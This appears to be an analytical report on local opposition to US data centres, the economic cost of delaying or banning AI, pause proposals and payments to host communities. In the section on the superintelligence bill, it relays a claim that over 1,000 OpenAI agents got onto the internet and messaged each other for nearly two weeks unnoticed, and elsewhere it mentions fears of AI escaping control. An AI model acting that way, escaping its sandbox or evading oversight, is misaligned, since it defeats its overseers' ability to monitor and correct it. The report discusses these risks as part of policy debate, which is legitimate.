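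Some firms also have a reason to emphasise one cause. GroundBreak Carolinas reports that a Bloom Energy survey found access to power was the greatest obstacle. Bloom makes fuel cells, which companies buy when they can't get power from the grid.

According to Goldman, a typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits, so one due to open in December 2026 would have needed them between December 2024 and June 2025. Heatmap found few cancellations before the second half of 2025, so opposition was then too rare to explain why a third or more of the capacity due in 2026 is late. The refusals of 2026 could have a much larger effect on the capacity due in 2028.

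Knuhtsen and colleagues found that opposition often ends proposals that exist only on paper, but rarely slows a project that has money, equipment and a signed grid connection. They put most of the rejected rezonings in the first group, along with Compass's withdrawal from the site near Manassas. They also noted that the Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centres, and that developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in Maine when its legislature voted for a statewide halt.

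This is the best available evidence that opposition has had little effect on capacity so far, but it dates from June. New York and Texas imposed their halts after that, and the November ballot measures followed. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported at the end of September that opposition and shortages were threatening even projects backed by large technology companies.

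### When the causes combine

Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico, shows why it can be impossible to identify a single cause of delay. STACK Infrastructure, the developer, planned to power the site with two gas-fired plants of its own, which needed air-pollution permits, turbines and a new pipeline.

1. Oracle's partners asked for a limit on each plant just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the point at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated in December 2025 that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other 388.
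2. On 20 March 2026 the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land.
3. Three days later, the state's environment department postponed its decision on the plants from April to July and ordered a public hearing. It had received about 7,155 comments, and the applicant was also about to change its plans.
4. In April, Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute far less but still need gas.
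5. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline, because it lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office.

Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027.

Opponents lengthened this process, but they weren't the only cause of delay. Turbines were so scarce that one application listed two makes, "depending on availability". The emissions limits would have applied even without any objections. A project with a grid connection would have avoided both the pipeline and most of the air permits. A tracker could record the delay as a power shortage, a permitting problem or opposition, and each label would be partly right.

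Opposition to a power line can delay a data centre that nobody opposes. If landowners block the route, the utility connects the data centre late and its owner reports a power delay. Gao (2026), in *Australia's AI build-out hits the grid*, described a possible example. NextDC, one of Australia's largest data-centre companies, cut its revenue forecast and capital spending in October because a Melbourne site would get its power connection late, although a hyperscaler had already signed up for the capacity. Gao listed the consent of communities along power lines among the constraints on Australian data centres, but that doesn't establish that residents caused this delay.

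Opposition may also be discouraging new power stations. American companies' plans for plants that burn fossil fuels, nearly all of them gas, grew by only 1% in the second quarter of 2026, after two years of much faster growth. Sam Silverman, a communications consultant, told Rives and Dlin that announcing such a plant had become bad publicity in an election year. Other analysts warned against concluding much from one quarter and thought companies might be busy with the plants they had already announced.

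Shortages help opponents in turn. A project that waits six years for a grid connection will probably face at least one local election before it opens, and its neighbours have more time to organise. If the developer installs gas turbines to avoid the wait, neighbours can also object to the noise and air pollution.

### What the 8% means

Opponents blocked or delayed about $198 billion of American projects in the first half of 2026. Egan reported that developers planned to start 2,441 data centres worth about $2.48 trillion between January 2026 and December 2028. The first figure is 8% of the second, which looks like the share of America's planned data centres lost to opposition.

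The $198 billion and the $2.48 trillion can't be compared directly, because the first covers six months of disputes and the second covers three years of construction. If the planned starts are spread evenly, six months of them are worth about $413 billion, and the disputed projects equal 48% of that. The $198 billion also includes the full value of every delayed project. In Data Center Watch's first report, blocked projects made up 28% of the total value. If the same share applies here, blocked projects account for about $55 billion.

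| What counts as lost | Share of three years of planned starts | Share of half a year of planned starts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything blocked or delayed ($198 billion) | 8% | 48% |
| Blocked projects only (about $55 billion) | 2% | 13% |

None of these percentages measures lost capacity, since developers can build elsewhere and many of the 2,441 projects would have failed anyway. The two sums also come from organisations with different lists. The disputed projects average about $1.65 billion each, compared with about $1 billion for the planned ones, so either opponents target larger projects or the organisations value projects differently. Egan's figure dates from August and may leave out projects that developers had already abandoned.

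Measuring the capacity lost to opposition would require knowing which refused projects would otherwise have opened, when they would have opened, and what developers built instead.

### Where the capacity goes instead

As long as transformers and turbines are the scarcest items, refusing a data centre may make little difference to how many are built nationally. Most projects that fail at a planning meeting have not ordered any equipment. If one has, the manufacturer can give its place in the queue to the next customer, so opponents help to decide where the equipment goes without changing the supply.

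Enough other projects seem to be waiting, since the 183 gigawatts with signed utility agreements are more than three times what Goldman expects to open in 2026 and 2027 together. Opposition would start to limit total capacity if developers ran short of sites with both power and local consent. That could happen in some regions well before it happens nationally.

Atlanta overtook northern Virginia for data-centre construction in the first half of 2026, according to Vincent. In May, S&P Global (2026) forecast that data centres' demand for power would grow during the year by about 35% in Georgia and 36% in Texas, grow by more than half in Ohio and Iowa, and more than double in Indiana. At least four Indiana counties had moratoria by then, so local bans don't prevent demand from growing quickly across a state.

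This growth does not prove that opposition pushed developers out of Virginia. Goldman's analysts say that developers choose sites mainly for available power and how soon they can serve a customer. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who give more direct evidence of how companies react to disputes, report that many withdraw before a vote so that other counties can't point to a public rejection. They then move, change the design or choose former industrial land that needs fewer approvals. Large companies often control several sites in advance for this purpose.

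Moving projects to other states may become harder. After the midterm elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Developers had been expanding in these states. But 191 gigawatts is twice the capacity Goldman expects the entire country to have at the end of 2027, so much of it must be distant or speculative.

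There is little sign so far that opposition has driven AI computing from America to other countries. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But a total since 2022 would barely show a move that began in the past few months.

Companies are also building in the Gulf. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, before most of the American cancellations. Cheap energy and government money are enough to explain the project. A company that goes abroad may face the same problems with power and consent, as happened with the delay in Melbourne.

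Data centres can avoid the grid queue by generating their own electricity, and this substitute has the most evidence behind it. Companies in North America have started early construction on about 55 gigawatts of on-site capacity, according to Rives and Dlin. In Bloom's survey, 61% of developers were prepared to supply their own power if a utility couldn't.

In February, only 3% of data centres due in 2026 planned to use on-site power alone. Under 10% of announced projects planned to use any on-site power, with or without a grid connection, but they made up nearly half of the announced capacity, so the largest projects depend on it most. About 80% of on-site power comes from gas, so many of these projects will need turbines, air permits and sometimes a pipeline. The Oracle project needed all three, and on-site power did not get it built sooner.

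A data centre in orbit would have constant sunlight and no neighbours to object, but the plans are at an early stage. Google announced in November 2025 that it aimed to launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. These couldn't replace a refused campus of several hundred megawatts, and orbital projects are unlikely to add capacity soon enough to make up for the refusals of 2026.

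### Has total computing capacity slowed?

Growth in the world's AI computing capacity slowed after 2023, before opposition became common, but has still been very fast since. Epoch AI estimates capacity from sales of AI chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy hardware after ChatGPT's release. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You.

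There are hints of a further slowdown within that period, but Epoch AI found them statistically insignificant, and they may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next chips. By contrast, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

A chip's nominal computing power also understates what companies can do with the chip. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. Newer chips do more of this work for the same nominal computing power. So a company that can't get permission for a second building can still increase its output by replacing the chips in the first, if the power supply and cooling can handle the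 new ones.

The largest data centres have also kept growing, with the record for computing capacity at a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. These projects need the most land and power, and are where a few successful protests could do the most harm.

Chip sales are an imperfect measure of working capacity, because sales can keep rising while companies store chips for buildings that aren't ready. Companies are unlikely to do this for long, since the hardware goes out of date in a few years. As with construction spending, any effect of the recent refusals on chip sales would come later.

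The effect of opposition would have to be large to be visible in the world's total AI computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If opposition removed a tenth of that capacity once and growth then continued at the same rate, the world would reach any given level about a month later. A shortage of sites that lowered the growth rate would matter much more, because the delay would lengthen every year.

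## Would slowing AI be as costly as The Economist says?

A short delay would probably cost much less than The Economist suggests, but a permanent halt could cost more than a fifth of American income by 2050. China would catch up in computing power only if America slowed down a great deal, though a smaller slowdown would be enough for it to catch up in the quality of its models. Local refusals of data centres have so far not come close to causing either slowdown.

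### What the West would lose

According to Stenlund, the editorial argues that slowing AI would deprive the West of growth, medicines and better public services, and that the West could lose its technological and military lead if China kept investing. Freiman reported only the lost benefits and described them as a loss to the whole world.

These arguments partly conflict. If China kept developing AI, it would produce some of the medicines and software, and Western patients and companies could buy them. The whole world would lose the benefits only if China slowed down too, in which case the West wouldn't fall behind.

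Lost investment is also a poor measure of the loss to society. When a developer abandons a $10 billion data centre, the money, electricians and transformers become available for something else. Society loses only the difference between what the data centre would have produced and what those resources produce instead. If Krugman is right that AI companies are spending more than they will earn back, that difference could be small or even negative.

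### How much growth is at stake

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists and reviewed earlier estimates, including those by Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, Aghion and Bunel, and Anton Korinek. Several of these concern total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

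| Estimate | Measure | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | 0.07 percentage points a year |
| Penn Wharton | Size of the economy | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| OECD | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year |
| Economists surveyed, if AI advances rapidly | GDP growth | 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% |
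| Korinek | Productivity growth with human-level AI | Could exceed 18% a year |

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers: the share of tasks AI could do (about 20%), the share of those that companies will find worth automating within ten years (23%), the labour cost saved on each (27%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The result is about 0.7% over a decade.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets 20% from a similar calculation. It replaces the 27% with 175%, a projection based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. But it leaves out the share of tasks worth automating, which amounts to assuming that companies will automate everything they can. Including that share lowers the 20% to about 4.6%, which is still more than six times Acemoglu's result.

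*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between low and high growth estimates mainly to whether they assume human-level AI that can improve itself. Low estimates mostly extrapolate from recent models. Yet economists who shared this assumption would still disagree about growth. Karger and colleagues asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists' median growth forecast was 3.5%, but their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1.0% to 7.0%. Disagreement about the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of the variation in long-run forecasts than disagreement about how soon it would arrive.

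Many economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI because some work is hard to speed up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several models of these "weak links". If AI did half of the economy's work instantly and at no cost, but the other half took as much labour as before, output would double once everyone had moved to the remaining work. After that, output would grow only as fast as people got better at that work.

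Some of the economists surveyed also named energy supply and data-centre construction times as limits on growth, so their forecasts already allow for part of the delay The Economist warns about.

The lowest estimates are becoming less plausible. Acemoglu's 27% comes from early studies of call-centre workers and writing tasks, and Aghion and Bunel started from what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* that by June 2026 the length of software tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Better models don't remove the weak links, but they increase the share of work that AI can take over.

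Faster growth would not necessarily make most people richer. The economists expected that if AI advanced rapidly, the wealthiest tenth of households would own 80% of American wealth by 2050, and about 10 million people would have lost their jobs to AI. In Korinek's model, wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains. The owners of AI companies would therefore bear much of the cost of a slowdown, and some workers might be better off for a while.

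### A delay or a permanent loss

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, puts American GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion with growth of 3.5% a year and $43.7 trillion with 2.5%. Suppose a slowdown held growth at 2.5% for some years before it rose to 3.5%. Each year of delay would leave the economy about 1% smaller than without the delay (1.025 divided by 1.035 is 0.990). A three-year delay would cost 2.9% of GDP, or $1.6 trillion in 2050. Never reaching the faster rate would cost $11 trillion, about seven times as much.

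The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger effects of AI, over the 24 years from the end of 2026. It shows how much smaller the economy would be in 2050.

| Growth that AI adds each year | Three-year delay | Ten-year delay | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 point (economists, rapid progress) | 2.9% | 9.3% | 21% |
| 4.5 points (top of the economists' range) | 12% | 35% | 64% |

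How long a slowdown lasts matters about as much as how large AI's effect is. If progress is rapid, a permanent halt costs more than a three-year delay would even at the top of the economists' range. These figures are rough because the 2.5% that economists expect anyway includes some progress in AI, and the first row extends Acemoglu's ten-year estimate to 2050.

A delay would cost less if AI raised income once instead of permanently speeding up its growth. Income would then rise three years late, but to the same level as without the delay. The delay would cost more if researchers left the field or chipmakers cancelled factories during the pause, because progress would not resume at its old speed.

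GDP also doesn't capture the permanent loss to people who die during a delay. A patient who dies in 2029 gains nothing from a drug that arrives in 2032 instead of 2028. This is a serious argument for speed, and its weight depends on how much AI can shorten drug development. Anthropic expects AI to make clinical trials more productive, but points out that intelligence alone can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

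### How far America would have to slow for China to catch up

The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, according to the Epoch AI figures cited earlier. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, so a slowdown in Europe alone would hardly affect the balance with China. The two countries' models are much closer, with the best Chinese ones some months behind the best American ones.

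The table shows how long China would take to catch up if America alone slowed down. It assumes that computing capacity would otherwise grow by 160% a year in both countries, the worldwide rate in the year to mid-2026, and that Chinese models start six months behind. A slowdown of a quarter means that American capacity grows by 120% a year instead, and that American models improve at three-quarters of their usual pace.

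| American slowdown | China draws level in computing power | China draws level in models |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | After 31 years | After 5 years |
| A quarter | After 12 years | After 2 years |
| Half | After 5 years | After 1 year |
| Complete halt | After 2 years | After 6 months |

Opposition to data centres has probably had a smaller effect than the one in the first row. The projects blocked in the first half of 2026 were worth about 13% of half a year's planned starts, and developers can replace many of them elsewhere. The last row is closer to a national ban. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that banning advanced AI in America would "hand China a strategic advantage" without removing the risks. For a ban that only America adopted, the calculation supports the claim about China's advantage.

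China might take longer than this. American export controls limit the chips it can buy, and its developers learn partly from American models, so they might also slow down if there were no new ones to copy. But even a small lead in models could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself quickly. A military lead also depends on how well armed forces use the models they have, so China might not need to match American computing power to gain one, and matching it might not be enough.

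### The case for more time

Many people who want to slow AI down agree with The Economist that AI could bring large benefits. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a ban on human-level AI and a treaty to enforce it. He told Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* that he was excited about cleaner energy and new materials. But he worries that an AI able to discover drugs can also develop biological weapons, and that one able to repair software can also attack it. The institute considers human extinction the main danger, because developers may build systems that nobody can switch off and that pursue goals nobody intended.

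The campaigners differ over what is most likely to go wrong. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought AI might escape human control, but considered conflict between countries and concentration of power more likely. If companies no longer need most people's work, those people lose the bargaining power it gave them. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Dispatches that a pause would leave open whether developers could ever safely start again.

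Anthropic's statement of 4 June 2026 gave the safety argument unusual weight because the company is one of the leading AI developers. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added in May. In a regular test of how much a model can speed up another program, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. The company warned that people might lose control of AI if it comes to design its own successors.

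Anthropic's evidence is weaker on judgement. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of them. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models proposed a better step only about 20% of the time. So Claude may already be able to speed up research without being able to direct it. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. That supports Anthropic's account of the speed-up, but doesn't establish how likely a loss of control is.

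Some commentators described the statement as a call for a pause. What Anthropic actually wanted was the option of one:

- Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.
- The agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a unilateral pause would achieve much less and mainly change who was in front. Requiring other developers to verifiably slow down or pause too largely avoids The Economist's objection about China, but makes a pause much harder to arrange. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

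Verification may be the hardest part. Anthropic noted that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suggests that the scale of AI infrastructure would complicate monitoring. That scale could also help, because a company can't easily hide a building that uses as much power as a city. Peter Barnett, a colleague of Bourgon's, proposed a register of AI chips and hardware that reports its location.

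The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) dismisses the worry on the grounds that humans are still around three years after an earlier call for a pause, and that unemployment was only 4.3%. The unemployment rate is relevant to claims about jobs, but it is weak evidence about whether developers could control a much more capable system. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share listing only days before its call. Warning that its products are powerful may attract investors, but a company selling shares also has good reason not to invite limits on its growth.

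The economic loss from a delay can be roughly compared with the risk it reduces. If a three-year delay makes the economy 2.9% smaller from then on, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it, the delay is worthwhile on economic grounds alone if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. With Acemoglu's estimate, 0.2 points would be enough. If lives are counted too, an even smaller reduction would justify the delay. But a badly designed pause could increase the danger by letting less careful developers take the lead, in which case it would not be worthwhile under any growth estimate.

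PauseAI US supports local control over data centres, but refusing them one at a time is a poor way to give researchers more time to make AI safer. If developers build elsewhere instead, researchers gain no time.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders also wants a moratorium on data centres.

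The bill's sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's office, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to stop development if safety fell behind, but the sponsors say they did nothing meaningful to keep those promises. The bill would replace voluntary promises with a legal duty, so no company would lose ground to its American competitors by stopping.

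The pause would be a delay, and would cost a few per cent of future income if the rules took three years. The ban could cause a permanent loss, depending on what counts as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban that broad would rule out much of what economists assumed when they forecast growth of 3.5%.

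By the earlier calculation, such a ban would cost about 21% of American GDP in 2050, and more each year after that. Supporters who consider catastrophe likely would still think the ban worthwhile. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Someone who puts the chance at 1% and counts only money would conclude from the same growth figures that the ban is not worthwhile.

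The bill may also cover AI that companies already use. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors had said that today's models can do this. If courts read the bill as covering those models, the ban would remove existing products as well as future ones.

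The sponsors want international agreements and export controls to keep China and other countries from building superintelligence. But their summary doesn't make the American ban conditional on any agreement, so The Economist's objection applies much more strongly to the bill than to Anthropic's proposal. The bill also has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Campaigners who count stopped projects as a success

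Some climate campaigners see a cancelled data centre as a benefit in itself. Adam McKay, who directed the film *Don't Look Up*, and Philip Eubanks, head of the Climate Emergency Fund, wrote in the Guardian in October 2026 that communities were winning fights against data centres and that donors should support them. The fund has put half its money towards local groups, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*.

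Climate campaigners argue that a gas power station built for a data centre can keep emitting for decades, whatever happens to the AI company it serves. In Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), the journalist Paris Marx added that technology companies had abandoned their own climate targets to build for AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using a model that includes AI's effect on economic growth. Campaigners can therefore doubt that faster growth is purely a benefit, since it may raise emissions as well as incomes.

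Stopping a single project does little for the climate if the developer moves it to another county. Rogers, Levin and Eubanks (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, count Meta's defeat at Zeewolde in the Netherlands among opponents' clearest victories. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* reports that the Dutch parliament then wrote the result into national law, but that a pause in Ireland, which nobody had voted for, lapsed in December 2025. Data centres used 23% of Irish electricity that year. A national law is more likely to reduce emissions than a local refusal, though a company can still build in another country.

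In money terms, the growth estimates mostly favour building. Environmental and health costs are projected at $25 billion a year, less than 0.1% of American GDP. Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of about the same size in the first year and roughly ten times that by the tenth year. The comparison would change if the projection left out much of the climate damage, or if people who suffer from that damage counted for more than people who gain from growth.

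### Whether a town may refuse

Residents can accept every growth estimate and still oppose a data centre. According to The Spectator, people ask of these projects, "What's in it for us?", and often conclude too little. When a city council banned data centres and called a public vote on a further ban, Common Dreams described the council as an example of "the strongest local democracy". On this view, a town doesn't owe the country its farmland or quiet, and outsiders don't gain a right to demand either because they would benefit.

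Developers reply that data centres are essential to unlocking AI's economic benefits (Fortune, 2025). One town's refusal makes almost no difference to the national total, but if every town refuses for that reason, no data centres get built and everyone loses the benefits. A refusal can also raise electricity bills in the state where the developer builds instead.

But a town that accepts a data centre also imposes costs on others. Households across the mid-Atlantic grid pay for capacity that data centres in Virginia need, and they had no vote on those projects. The reply therefore supports letting states or regions decide more than it supports overruling every town that refuses. It is also weaker when the developer could offer more. If the national gain is as large as The Economist believes, there should be enough money to compensate the neighbours, unless they object to losing something that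 money can't replace.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Opponents of data centres disagree about the facts. Marx called the idea that AI might decide to wipe out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and a distraction from present harms, while Bourgon's institute considers extinction the main danger. The Economist and Bourgon would both welcome new medicines and cleaner energy, and much of their dispute is about how likely developers are to lose control of AI and whether a pause would help. Better evidence could narrow that dispute, as well as the disputes over growth, China's ability to catch up and whether refused projects move elsewhere.

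Other disagreements are about values and would remain even with perfect forecasts. Even if people agreed on the chance of a catastrophe and the number of jobs at risk, they could still differ over how much income they would give up to reduce that chance, and whether higher total income makes up for the lost jobs. They could also disagree about whether a town's consent should outweigh a national benefit, and how much today's patients and future generations should count.

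The survey by Karger and colleagues gives some evidence that values matter. Economic forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups, but the groups wanted very different policies. For example, 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Some of that gap may reflect different beliefs about how well a guarantee would work, but the groups' forecasts of AI's effects are too similar to explain it.

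## Would The Economist's four remedies reduce the opposition?

The four remedies would probably reduce opposition to AI a little, but there is not much evidence that they would turn a hostile town in favour of a data centre. Ranked by how well the evidence supports them, they come in a different order from The Economist's:

1. Rules against specific dangers. In a survey experiment, mandatory safeguards sharply reduced support for banning a local data centre.
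2. Sharing the gains. A bonus deal averted a strike at Samsung, but some residents regard a developer's money as a bribe.
3. AI in public services. Frequent users of AI are somewhat keener on data centres, but perhaps only because people who like AI use it more.
4. Better statistics. Accurate figures would confirm some complaints and refute others.

Stenlund and Freiman reported the remedies as general aims and named no tax, law or sum of money, so the remedies can be judged only by what companies and governments have tried.

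### Paying the neighbours

The most direct way to share the gains from a data centre is to pay the people who live near it. Hoplamazian (2026) reported in *Want an Animal Shelter?* that AI companies were offering towns more as public opinion turned against them. The table combines her examples with offers reported in eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026), The Mirror's *De Soto city council postpones step toward $7.5 billion data center campus* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*.

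| Place | Who pays | What they offered or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | NorthPoint Development | $165 million fund, including $10,000 for each household |
| Maryland | The project's developers | $110 million, including a $30 million school |
| De Soto, Kansas | Digital Realty | $20 million in household tax and utility credits over ten years |
| Ellis County, Texas | Compass Datacenters | $15 million animal shelter |
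| Saline, Michigan | OpenAI, Oracle and others | $10 million for a recreation centre |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | Meta | $50,000 bonuses for teachers |

NorthPoint's package is 50% larger than the Maryland one, which the headline in Tom's Hardware called the biggest. Most of these sums are tiny compared with the cost of the projects. The $10 million in Saline is about 0.02% of the $43 billion that Hoplamazian gave as the data centre's cost. That money went to the city's recreation centre, although the data centre is in the neighbouring township, whose board had refused to rezone the land.

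NorthPoint's offer in Hazle Township is the most generous to individual households, and some households have rejected it. The company wants to build a data centre for Amazon below Eagle Rock Resort, a gated community. Residents learned of the project in late 2024, when they heard chainsaws clearing more than 500 hectares. They won a court order that halted construction, and the township adopted a moratorium. NorthPoint has been sending them letters promising $10,000 per household once the first building is in service. The rest of NorthPoint's fund would pay for a new police station, lower rubbish fees and other local benefits.

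Ed Negra, a retired resident who has received four of these letters, told the news agency AFP, "I call it a bribe." His neighbour Jeff Fasnacht agreed and called the money "a drop in the bucket" compared with what his home could lose in value. On a $300,000 house, $10,000 would cover a fall of about 3%.

Electricity bills can't be the main reason that people who moved to a forest for their retirement turn down $10,000. Data centres add roughly $130 a year to a bill like Ryan Crow's in southeastern Pennsylvania, so the money would cover the increase for more than 75 years.

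AFP's interviews don't show what the whole township thinks. One in six residents lives below the poverty line, and Fasnacht himself said that $10,000 was a lot of money for a young couple living from one pay cheque to the next. The offer might have been more welcome before the lawsuit, when residents had less reason to think NorthPoint was paying them to drop it.

An older study found that money can make people less willing to accept an unwanted facility. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a store for radioactive waste. About 51% said yes. When the researchers repeated the question with an offer of several thousand dollars a year for each resident, only 25% said yes, and raising the offer made almost no difference. They concluded that many villagers had been willing to accept the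 waste out of civic duty, and that the payment weakened that motive.

The effect is probably smaller for data centres. Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere, but few Americans feel a duty to host a building for Amazon, so a payment would reduce their goodwill less. Still, the Swiss result suggests that a developer who doubles a refused offer may gain nothing.

### The offer in De Soto

In De Soto, Kansas, Digital Realty made its offer to residents before the city council had decided on its data center. *Second hyper-scale data center moves forward in De Soto* (Ledonne, 2026) reported that the city's planning commission approved the plan in late September 2026, while opponents were petitioning for a ban. Two weeks later, CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026) described an offer of $1,000 a year to every household for ten years. According to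 The Mirror, the credits would be "up to" $1,000 and cost $20 million in total, enough to give 2,000 households the full amount for ten years.

The public would in effect give the company some of this money back. Under the plan, the campus would join a special tax district, and Digital Realty would receive 80% of the project's new property tax to cover eligible costs. The credits would cost the company $2 million a year, so it would receive more than it spends on them if the new tax exceeded $2.5 million a year, or 0.03% of the campus's $7.5 billion value. A resident could reasonably ask why the company doesn't simply pay the tax. The city says it would still gain, because it expects about $6 million a year in sales tax on the electricity alone, and some of the property tax would help clean up a former ammunition plant.

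On 19 November the council postponed its decision on both the plan and the tax district because members wanted more time to read a 150-page document, so it is too early to tell whether the offer has worked. Digital Realty has also reduced the plan from nine buildings to two since the summer, and expects them to use an average of 5,000 gallons (19,000 litres) of water a day, excluding irrigation. If opposition in De Soto weakens, the smaller plan may explain more of the change than the money does.

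### Agreements that a town can enforce

In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises a community specific things, such as money, jobs or limits on noise, in a contract the community can enforce. People in and around McLean County, Illinois, disagree about whether such contracts build trust or are empty promises, according to *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean* (Howell, 2026).

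The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) compares ten signed agreements and draws on interviews with officials, water-utility staff and campaigners in several states. Even officials with years of experience with data centres had learned about these agreements only in the previous six months. They saw an agreement as a supplement to zoning rules, because it can bind one developer but can't close a gap in the law.

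Some of the promises are also untested, such as a developer's agreement to remove an empty building. Several interviewees did not know of any data centre that had closed. A town might have to enforce that agreement against a bankrupt company, so a deposit or a guarantee from the tenant would protect the town better than a promise.

Secrecy is a more immediate problem. Local officials often negotiate with developers in private under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026). The organisation obtained some of the signed agreements only through public-records requests. Residents who learn about a project and the payment attached to it at the same time have good reason to suspect that somebody has bribed their council. Publishing the terms before a vote would weaken the developer's bargaining position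 somewhat, but it would remove one reason for calling the payment a bribe.

Politicians in both parties now encourage such deals. According to Hoplamazian, the energy office of Wes Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor, told counties to draw up "wish lists" for developers. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, proposed free electricity for towns that host data centres.

### Promises to cover power costs

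Free electricity addresses the complaint about bills more directly than a swimming pool does. It would save a household with a bill like Crow's about $2,900 a year. But electricity prices rise for everyone on the same grid, including customers in the next county, who wouldn't get the town's free power.

Technology companies have made broader promises. Platformer reported that they were offering to pay for increases in electricity rates and for their data centres' infrastructure. How much this helps depends on which costs they mean. Paying for power lines and substations would not offset the rise in wholesale prices, which made up about two-thirds of the increase for households in the Texas forecast for 2030.

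Fully compensating customers would be affordable. PJM's market monitor attributed $29.4 billion of capacity costs over four auctions to data centres, or about $7.4 billion a year. That is roughly 1% of what the four main hyperscalers expect to spend worldwide in 2026. But these companies don't own all the data centres in PJM's area, and much of the cost was for unbuilt ones, so it is unclear who should pay.

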